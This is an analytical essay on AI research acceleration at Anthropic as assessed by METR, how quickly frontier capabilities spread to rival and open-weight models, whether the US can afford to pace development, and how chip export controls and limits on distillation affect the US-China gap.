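METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about a leading developer. Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data on released and unreleased models, compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

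The public can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing evidence of how a leader speeds up would help followers do the same.

The remaining evidence is mainly a chart of Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic detects acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines and comparing their slopes. The ratio of the slopes depends on where the first line starts. Mowshowitz says the comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra says it is the twelve months before October 2025.

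dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways. A substantial jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matches the data well. This version still contains an acceleration, but a smaller one, and a larger model could explain the jump. Two of the internal models share their dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent pace of 29 points a year on that index, this is about three weeks of progress, so dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same model.

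The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica reports that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. This is probably because OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, so the industry's earlier pace was higher than Anthropic's. If so, part of Anthropic's doubling was catch-up, as nostalgebraist suspects. Pooling laboratories usually exaggerates acceleration, but here it corrects for comparing Anthropic only with its own slower past.

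The difference between 2 and 1.4 grows in a takeoff model. Cotra reasons that if overall progress has doubled in speed and compute growth hasn't sped up, software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 for uncertainty. Because labour is only one of two inputs to research, the speed-up of researchers must be roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because months of faster research have already used up the easier ideas, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Starting from 1.4, the same steps give a software speed-up of 1.6 to 1.8 and a labour speed-up of only about 3, before adjusting for the used-up ideas.

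A policy decision also depends on this comparison. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but it would not have if its progress were 1.4 times the industry's earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

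An acceleration of 1.4 times would still be important if AI caused it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

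### Would automated researchers benefit from catch-up too?

One argument for keeping catch-up rates in takeoff models is that AIs doing research could exploit existing models just as followers do. A laboratory could have these AIs distil its best model into one that needs less compute, then run more copies on the same chips. Epoch AI includes this in the feedback loop, which can operate by increasing the number of AIs as well as by making them smarter.

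The argument is sound, but the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run a model, which can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train it. Gundlach and colleagues' adjusted estimate is that the compute needed to run a model of a given ability fell only about threefold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could, after one year, run three times as many copies of a model as capable as today's best. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, that would raise the laboratory's research input by a factor of 1.7. Using the training catch-up rate of 20 instead would give a factor of 4.5.

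Redwood Research thinks efficiency at a fixed capability is easier to improve at first than frontier capability, but probably has a lower ceiling. Automated research could then get a quick boost from copies that are cheaper to run, even if better models were slow to arrive. Each new frontier model would give the AI researchers something new to compress, but how often that happens depends on how fast the frontier advances.

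## How soon do frontier capabilities spread, and what if the leader slows down?

A frontier capability spreads in stages. Another developer matches it, someone publishes a downloadable model that has it, and eventually a model small enough to run on a home computer has it too. We call these delays the rival lag, the download lag and the hardware lag. A government worried about military competition will care most about the rival lag, and one worried about criminals will care more about the other two.

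Chinese developers' rival lag has averaged seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The download lag is currently barely longer, because Moonshot publishes its models' weights soon after launch. It planned to release Kimi K3's weights after 11 days and released Kimi K3.1 Pro's after 12. But the company chooses to do this, and if it had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the download lag on 3 December 2026 could have been as long as 177 days instead of 93, since the next model Raschka lists is Amazon's Ergo.

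The hardware lag is harder to estimate, and this calculation is rough. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 550 gigabytes, about 17 times the memory of a high-end gaming card with 32 gigabytes. If training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, a catch-up rate of 10 to 20 means that the parameters needed for a given ability fall by a factor of 3.2 to 4.5 a year. A 17-fold reduction then takes about two to two and a half years. Ergo was already six months behind the frontier, so its abilities would reach a gaming card about two and a half to three years after they first appeared there.

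Narrow skills arrive much sooner. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and released at the same time, fits on such a card. On AIME 2024 it scored within seven points of OpenAI's o1, which was only weeks old, though it was weaker on the science questions of GPQA. For people who can't rent a server, the hardware lag can therefore be a month or two for competition mathematics and years for broad knowledge.

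### Why leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread

Falling costs might seem certain to erode a leader's advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they needn't. Their model has two steps. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

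Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better methods improve f_a. Either change has an "access effect", which lowers the cost of a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which raises the performance a given investment buys. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More people could afford to train that classifier in 2021, and anyone still willing to spend $1,000 could train a better one.

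Suppose the compute needed for any capability falls tenfold a year, and a new capability takes the leader 10^26 FLOP. A company that can use 10^25 FLOP gets it after one year, and a university group with 10^22 gets it after four. By then the leader has newer capabilities, and if nobody's compute budget changes, it keeps a tenfold compute advantage over the company and a 10,000-fold advantage over the university group indefinitely.

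Pilz and colleagues point out that the biggest investors have raised their budgets fastest. If the leader's compute grows 3.5-fold a year while the company's stays fixed, the company will be about 1.5 years behind on capabilities the leader first reaches one year from now, and 2.1 years behind on those the leader first reaches in two years. Measured lags have not lengthened like this, even though some followers have a tenth of the leaders' compute or less. Either the followers' compute has grown about as fast as the leaders', or borrowing has made up the difference.

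The leader's advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further efficiency while followers can still catch up. A ceiling doesn't help followers where only relative performance counts, as in algorithmic trading, where a tiny speed advantage can win most of the profit.

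The model implies that, for a time, only a few large developers will have dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues want those developers to use that time to test their models, share what they learn and build defences. But they note that some dangerous capabilities may first appear in specialised models that need little compute, such as tools for biology. They also note that some technologies may favour attackers so strongly that even a better model can't provide a defence.

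Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone trains their own models and benefits equally from new methods, then relax both assumptions. Published weights speed diffusion by letting people skip the cost of training. Secrecy slows it, because methods then spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023.

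### A forecast that the lag would reach zero

On 22 June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, published a forecast titled *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin (2026) started from a popular chart of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December.

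Dborin didn't believe it, so he repeated the analysis on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis made available. The average lag stayed almost flat over the whole period, at just under five months. Much of the improvement came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most other measures, the lag had grown moderately.

The flat average counts some results more than once, because its 18 measures include the Intelligence Index itself and three other composite indices. They also include the three tests that Artificial Analysis had dropped from the index in January. If nobody runs new models on a test, its measured lag keeps growing whatever the models can do, so part of the growth outside coding may be an artefact. Even so, the breakdown shows why the straight line was a bad forecast. Open models had closed at least 13 months of the gap in coding, and with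 only one or two months left, they couldn't close that much again.

Raschka put the lag on 3 December at 93 days, not zero. That day, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 368 points to 337 on the Progress Index. Dborin extrapolated a different index, but K3.1 Pro was well behind on the new version of that one too.

The lags at release aren't evidence of a trend toward zero either. K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days, only a week shorter than the 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights came out in 2024.

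On Epoch's index the gap was wider. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) gave K3.1 Pro's score as 162, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded on 23 April, exactly six months before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. Moonshot still moved faster than scaling01 had forecast, passing Claude Mythos Preview's estimated score of about 161 after six and a half months instead of 8.6, though the one-point difference is well within the error of the scores.

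### When the leader changes its behaviour

Dborin's straight-line extrapolation failed while leaders were releasing models as fast as they could. Extrapolating the lag would be even less reliable if leaders slowed down, because past lags were measured while followers could learn from a frontier that kept advancing.

In 2026, leading developers and many of their employees called for "pacing", meaning deliberately slower development of frontier AI. A common objection was that China would overtake the United States. mtslive's *America First* points out that this objection is in tension with another popular claim, that Chinese developers stay close by copying. Anthropic, for instance, says they have stayed close through export-control loopholes and large-scale distillation. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American development would slow Chinese development too, even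 without a treaty.

mtslive admits that the evidence for this consists mostly of "a few interesting tweets", and that Chinese laboratories have invented techniques which American ones now use. The essay suggests a new metric: the share of each non-American release that derives from the public capabilities of American models. Nobody knows that share, but its effect is easy to work out for a range of values.

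Suppose a follower is five months behind the leader and both normally advance at the same pace, so that progress can be measured in months of normal work. The leader then stops all development for 12 months but keeps selling its existing models. The follower keeps borrowing at the usual rate until it matches the leader's best model and has nothing left to borrow. Progress from its own work continues at the same rate throughout.

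With full dependence, the follower advances five months to the frontier and stops. With half dependence, it continues past the frontier at half speed for the remaining seven months, which takes it 3.5 months further. With no dependence, it advances the full 12 months. The last column shows what would happen if the leader kept working at its normal pace but released and published nothing.

| Share of follower's progress that is borrowed | Follower's progress, in months | Result if the leader pauses | Result if the leader works in secret |
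|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | Level | Follower 12 months behind |
| Half | 8.5 | Follower 3.5 months ahead | Follower 8.5 months behind |
| None | 12 | Follower 7 months ahead | Follower 5 months behind |

Even a fully dependent follower catches up during a pause, because it can keep learning from existing models. mtslive is right that such a follower couldn't overtake the leader, but the leader would still lose its advantage. To keep it, the leader would also have to stop followers from learning from those models at the start of the pause. The fully dependent follower would then stay five months behind, and the half-dependent one would end up one month ahead.

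A chart of public models would look the same whether the leader paused or spent a year advancing in secret, because in both cases the follower would catch up with a public frontier that had stopped moving. Under secrecy, however, the real gap would grow unless the follower were fully independent of the leader. mtslive hints at secrecy as an option when it says that slowing the release of new capabilities needn't slow internal progress much. But a company that keeps advancing in secret does not reduce any danger that comes from development itself.

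Shorter or milder slowdowns would set the leader back far less. After a one-month pause, the leader would still be four months ahead of a follower that borrowed nothing, which supports Abu Baker's view that the United States could stop for a month without losing its lead. If the leader worked at half speed for a year, that follower would end the year only one month ahead. A leader that fell behind could also start borrowing, particularly if the new leader published its weights.

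### Home-grown and US-derived capabilities

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make the same point about policy. They want American companies to slow down together even if no deal with China is possible, so what matters to them is how large the gap would be during the slowdown.

They divide the sources of Chinese capability into two groups. Home-grown capabilities come from domestic compute, talent and data. US-derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments (practice tasks used in reinforcement learning), espionage, returning staff, and Chinese developers' use of American models in their work. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large relative to how hard it would be to stop.

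The split is useful, but the US-derived share is not the same as the borrowed share in the pause example, because several of these sources would still help a follower that had reached the frontier. Smuggled chips keep working whether or not American laboratories are training new models. A Chinese engineer who writes code with Claude can use it to build something better than Claude. Companies that sell training environments could go on selling them, and might look for more foreign customers if American laboratories bought fewer. The clearest exception is distillation from a fixed set of models, which becomes less useful as the follower approaches their level. A follower could therefore get most of its capability from the United States and still advance at close to its usual speed during an American pause.

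A follower could also become less dependent on other developers' models during the pause. If it ran out of stronger models to distill and hired experts instead, as Millidge thinks possible in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), then within the year its own work would supply part of the progress that had come from distillation.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes borrowing as a deliberate Chinese strategy, which some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, while using smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep its models one to two years behind instead of four to five. By those figures, borrowing narrows the gap by about three years. But the figures describe the size of the gap, not how fast China would progress alone. A country that stayed a constant four years behind without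 help would be advancing as fast as the leader, and would overtake it if the leader paused for more than four years.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, argues that the US can. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below full speed, for example by capping its compute, while continuing to deploy AI. He accepts the safety case for pacing and considers only national security.

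The main argument is that a lead of a few months in research matters less than a lead of several years in compute. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory's advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The American laboratory could match its rival's research speed with under a third of its own compute, or use twice as much compute as its rival for research and still have over 40% left for safety and security.

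Parrack expects the two-to-one option to increase the American lead, but that holds only if the follower relies on its own research. If the follower's research is 1.9 times slower but its lag has stayed roughly constant, its own research can account for only about 53% of its progress, and the rest must come from elsewhere. This is close to the half-dependence case, although the calculation assumes Parrack's rough estimate is correct and the two teams are equally productive per unit of compute.

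By the square-root rule, an American laboratory that used twice as much compute for research as its rival would advance at about 75% of its present speed. A rival that kept borrowing would close a five-month gap in about 20 months. It couldn't then get ahead through its own research, because that would advance at only 53% of the American laboratory's present speed. If the United States stopped the borrowing, its lead would grow by almost three months a year.

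Security therefore matters as much to the argument as compute does. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing a model's weights or copying its methods, and says that pacing would give laboratories time to protect themselves. They would probably need government help against a foreign state. Continued deployment makes protection harder, because rivals can train their own models on the outputs of any model on public sale.

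Parrack also thinks pacing might slow development little, if at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and more careful work might avoid such setbacks. That is plausible for accidents caused by haste, but one company's bad year doesn't show how many accidents a slower pace would have prevented.

If research gave neither country an advantage, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including defenders against cyberattacks. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research and one American laboratory matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. If three American laboratories each matched it separately, the ratio would fall only to 15.

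The essay considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. This would reduce the American advantage but not remove it. If the leading American laboratory held a quarter of the national compute, it would still have 2.25 times as much as a fully pooled Chinese project, and its research would be about 1.5 times as fast. Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown, which is more serious because every figure in the argument depends on the compute ratio.

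The remaining objection to slowing down is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. This is a real possibility because measurements of the lead differ. K3.1 Pro was six months behind on one index at its launch and about two months behind on another when its weights were released. A four-month pause would be safe with a six-month lead but too long with a two-month lead, at least against a follower that needed no help. American laboratories could lower the risk by slowing down gradually and checking the gap as they go, but they could miss models that Chinese developers keep private.

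## What does the lag say about the value of export controls?

Parrack's case for slowing down depends on America's advantage in compute, which the US government tries to protect with export controls on AI chips. The controls are four years old, and Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. That lag alone doesn't show whether the controls have failed, because when training gets cheaper as fast as it has lately, even a severe chip shortage sets a developer back by only months.

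### The controls in late 2026

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration also halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, but it allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been refusing nearly all applications to export two better chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to China. In January 2026 it began judging them case by case (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Selling the most advanced chips to China is still illegal.

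Companies then asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent. But the BIS tables list these sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Some H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under China's own import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Most of each company's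 allowance has to stay outside mainland China.

The gap between approvals and deliveries matters because the approved quantity is so large. If all 879,000 chips were as fast as an H200 and ran for three months at 40% of their top speed, they could perform about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 27 times the 10^26 FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop them from getting round the controls this way. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit is a chip's speed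 in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so about 760 H200s would reach the threshold.

In three months, at the same 40% of top speed, 760 H200s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, over half of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. A data centre can still rent out a useful amount of compute without triggering the rule. A Chinese company could rent from several such centres, provided they aren't networked to work as one. That would be enough for many small experiments but not for one very large training run. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

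The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, mainly to prevent smuggling. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House committee says some of Nvidia's licence applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. We can infer little from these cases about how many chips China gets this way.

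Congress may soon tighten the controls further. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills that lawmakers want in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The bill was not yet law in early December.

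### Why a short lag proves little

Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, describes an American lead that seemed to shrink from three years or more in late 2022, by some experts' estimates, to months by the time of DeepSeek-R1. In July 2026, when Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, it looked like weeks. This apparent narrowing happened after the export controls began, so if their purpose was to keep China behind, they seem to have failed.

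This argument is flawed because it compares today's lag with the lag in 2022, rather than with the lag China would have today if it had been free to buy chips all along. Nobody can observe that hypothetical lag. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up in 2024, or they might be exactly where they are now.

Chips also can't explain most of the early lead. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a three-year lag corresponds to a thousandfold compute disadvantage, but most current estimates of the compute gap are between threefold and tenfold. Most of the lead in 2022 must have come from know-how, which chip controls don't stop from spreading.

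Borrowing can also hide a real shortage of chips, because distillation keeps a follower's lag shorter than its own chips would allow. The shortage would become visible only if the borrowing stopped.

Controls also take years to have their full effect, because chips that a company already owns keep working. DeepSeek trained R1, the model that convinced many people the controls had failed, on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell in China until the 2023 rules banned them.

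Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall compute gap hadn't changed much, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. It expected the overall gap to widen in the near term, because American companies were building data centres with millions of chips while Chinese companies faced export controls and weaker domestic chips. If that is right, much of the controls' effect is still to come.

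### Converting compute into months

We can estimate how long a lag a chip shortage should cause. Suppose the leader first reaches a capability with a certain amount of compute and the follower has D times less. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of g each year, the follower can afford it after t years, when

g^t = D

t = log D / log g

A tenfold disadvantage therefore puts the follower about 25 months behind if g is 3, but only 10 months behind if g is 16, the median from MIRI's data. If the follower's own compute doubles every year, g becomes 2g and the lag is even shorter. The table gives the lag in months.

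| Yearly fall in compute needed | 3.5-fold disadvantage | 10-fold disadvantage | 10-fold, follower's compute doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 14 | 25 | 15 |
| 6 times | 8 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 times | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| 16 times | 5 | 10 | 8 |

The formula assumes that the follower learns each more compute-efficient method as soon as it exists and puts the same share of its compute into its best model as the leader does. Neither assumption is quite true, but the results are close enough to the measured lags to be useful. At a rate of 16 times a year, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would be seven months behind, which is the average lag of Chinese models, so a short lag is compatible with a large shortage of compute.

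The lag can shrink even if no more chips are getting through. With everyone's chips unchanged, if efficiency grows 16-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the lag from a tenfold shortage falls from 25 months to 10. Faster progress in efficiency therefore makes the same controls look weaker when we measure their effect in months.

The 10-month lag already assumes that followers can learn from stronger models, because MIRI's factor of 16 comes from data that include distilled models. Adjusting the lag again for distillation would count it twice. For example, if distillation reduces a follower's disadvantage by a factor of four, lowering the tenfold disadvantage to 2.5 while still using 16 would wrongly give a lag of four months.

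Subtracting the saving from distillation is reasonable only if the rate used excludes distillation. The main estimate by Ho and colleagues, sixfold per year, excludes models known to be distilled. At that rate, a tenfold disadvantage corresponds to a lag of 15 months. A fourfold saving from distillation would remove nine of those months and leave six. The fourfold figure is only an example, since the real saving is uncertain.

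### How much of the gap is due to the controls?

Estimates of the compute gap depend on which companies are compared. Epoch estimates a gap of more than tenfold between Anthropic and two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, and says the gap between OpenAI and these start-ups is even wider. By contrast, Parrack puts the gap between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5-fold, and the gap between the two countries at ninefold.

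Some of the compute gap would exist under free trade, because American companies have more money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. Microsoft's spending was about 4.5 times Alibaba's planned average of about $18 billion a year. If both paid the same chip prices, Microsoft could still buy about 4.5 times as much new compute.

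What the controls add to the lag is therefore

added lag = log(D with controls / D without controls) / log g

If the disadvantage is tenfold with controls and would be 4.5-fold without them, the controls add three to four months to the lag when g is 16 and about nine months when g is 3. If the disadvantage is only 3.5-fold, as Parrack estimates for leading laboratories, the difference in spending more than explains it and the controls add nothing.

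These are rough estimates, because the ratios come from different companies and Alibaba might spend much more if it could buy the best chips. It is also unclear what free trade would look like, since China now licenses imports itself and might still limit purchases to protect its own chipmakers even if the US lifted every restriction. But the calculation shows that the same measured lag is consistent with export controls having an effect of anywhere from zero to nine months, depending on assumptions that can't be tested using the lag alone.

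Chinese developers' accounts are also evidence. Epoch quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Zhipu has reason to want more state support, and the remark is not specifically about chips. Still, a Chinese executive gains little commercially by telling customers that foreign rivals are pulling ahead.

The licence applications suggest more directly that chips are scarce. Companies don't ask to sell 3.4 million chips in six months unless they expect buyers to want them, though some may have asked for more than they needed, hoping to have part of the request approved.

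### What a lag in months leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of the lag would leave out much of what laboratories use chips for. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips can test far fewer ideas. This matters less for catching up, where others have already found out what works, than for advancing the frontier. The lag therefore measures catching up, where a shortage of chips hurts least. If the controls mainly prevent Chinese laboratories from making their own discoveries, they could be doing what their supporters hope even if the lag stayed at seven months indefinitely.

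Chips also determine how many people can use a model. Even if the lag were zero, the United States would still have the ninefold advantage in AI workers that Parrack describes.

Benchmark scores can hide a shortage of chips because they don't measure the compute used to produce each answer. Kimi K3 works slowly on office tasks, and such slowness is a bigger handicap for a company with few chips than for one with many.

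Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so users abroad can run the models on their own hardware without using China's scarce chips. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But China still needs chips for its own factories, hospitals and army.

The shortage may matter more as AI does more of the research. Epoch points out that companies with more compute can run more copies of their best models as researchers, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. In that case, past lags would understate how much chips will matter.

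### Do the controls make China stronger?

Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. He argues that scarcity has forced Chinese laboratories to get more out of each chip and has made the government treat self-sufficiency in chips as a national emergency.

Chan's examples of efficiency research include DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which saves computation and memory on long texts, and Moonshot's use of four-bit numbers to make a model cheaper to run. American laboratories also work on low-precision arithmetic, but he says efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

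Export controls could plausibly push Chinese developers to invent more efficient methods, but it would be surprising if those methods made up for the missing chips. DeepSeek had less money as well as fewer chips than the leaders, so it would have had reason to economise even without the controls. Chinese developers also publish so much that American ones can adopt their methods, so only methods that the leaders can't or don't use would narrow the gap.

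The argument about domestic chips is stronger. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies had 41% of it in 2025. In April 2026 Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips that year, and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 chips. Together these would outnumber the American chips BIS approved in six months, though each Chinese chip is less powerful.

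Market share overstates this progress, however. If Chinese companies sold 10 chips for every 90 of Nvidia's and the controls then cut Nvidia's sales to 14, the Chinese share would rise from 10% to about 42% even if Chinese companies sold no more chips than before. China's output has grown, but measuring that growth requires production figures.

Banning chip sales to China gives Huawei customers, but the controls on chipmaking tools make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so they have to print each layer in several passes on older machines. This raises costs and ruins more chips. Chan calls manufacturing capacity China's main bottleneck in the near term. The factories plan to increase their advanced output fivefold within one to two years, and a laboratory in Shenzhen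 has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, although commercial use is probably years away.

On this view, the value of the controls depends on when the lead matters most. If the next two or three years are decisive, slowing China now could be worthwhile even if it leads to a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If AI spreads gradually through the economy over decades, Chan's warning carries more weight. He wants to keep the controls selective rather than abolish them, and to put most of America's effort into its own AI industry.

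### Limits on chips and limits on distillation

Limits on chips make distillation more attractive, because a follower can make up for some of its missing compute by training on a rival's outputs. Chan describes distillation as one way Chinese laboratories cope with scarce compute, though he doesn't think it fully explains their progress. Conversely, a laboratory without a strong teacher model can train on its own model's best attempts, as Millidge suggests, but that takes more chips than distillation.

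The two kinds of limit therefore strengthen each other. Followers can distil more if Washington restricts only chips, or buy more chips if it restricts only distillation. Restricting both leaves them with slower options, such as hiring experts or waiting for domestic chips. In the example with a yearly factor of 6, ending distillation would lengthen the lag from 6 months to 15 if the follower still had a tenth of the leader's compute. But if the follower could buy enough chips to cut the leader's compute advantage to 3.5-fold, the lag would be only about 8 months.

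But limits on distillation can't fully replace limits on chips. They might lengthen the lag by as many months, but they wouldn't limit how many experiments a follower can run or how many AI agents it can deploy. Anyone worried about the size of a Chinese AI workforce therefore has to care about chips, though someone worried mainly about China having a particular capability early could reasonably prefer to restrict distillation.

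Chip export controls and restrictions on distillation also fail in different ways. If the US government regrets allowing a chip sale, the buyer can still use the chips for years, whereas Anthropic can close a distiller's account the same day it decides to. But the distiller can open new accounts or switch to another company's model, and keep using the data it has already collected. Nobody can restrict distillation from open-weight models that are already public.

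Chip controls reduce Nvidia's and AMD's sales and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. They also burden data centres in countries that are not America's rivals and strain relations with Beijing, which has called the proposed measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Limits on distillation reduce hardware sales less, but they require AI companies to monitor their customers more closely and hide more of their models' reasoning, which makes the models less useful to honest customers and outside researchers.
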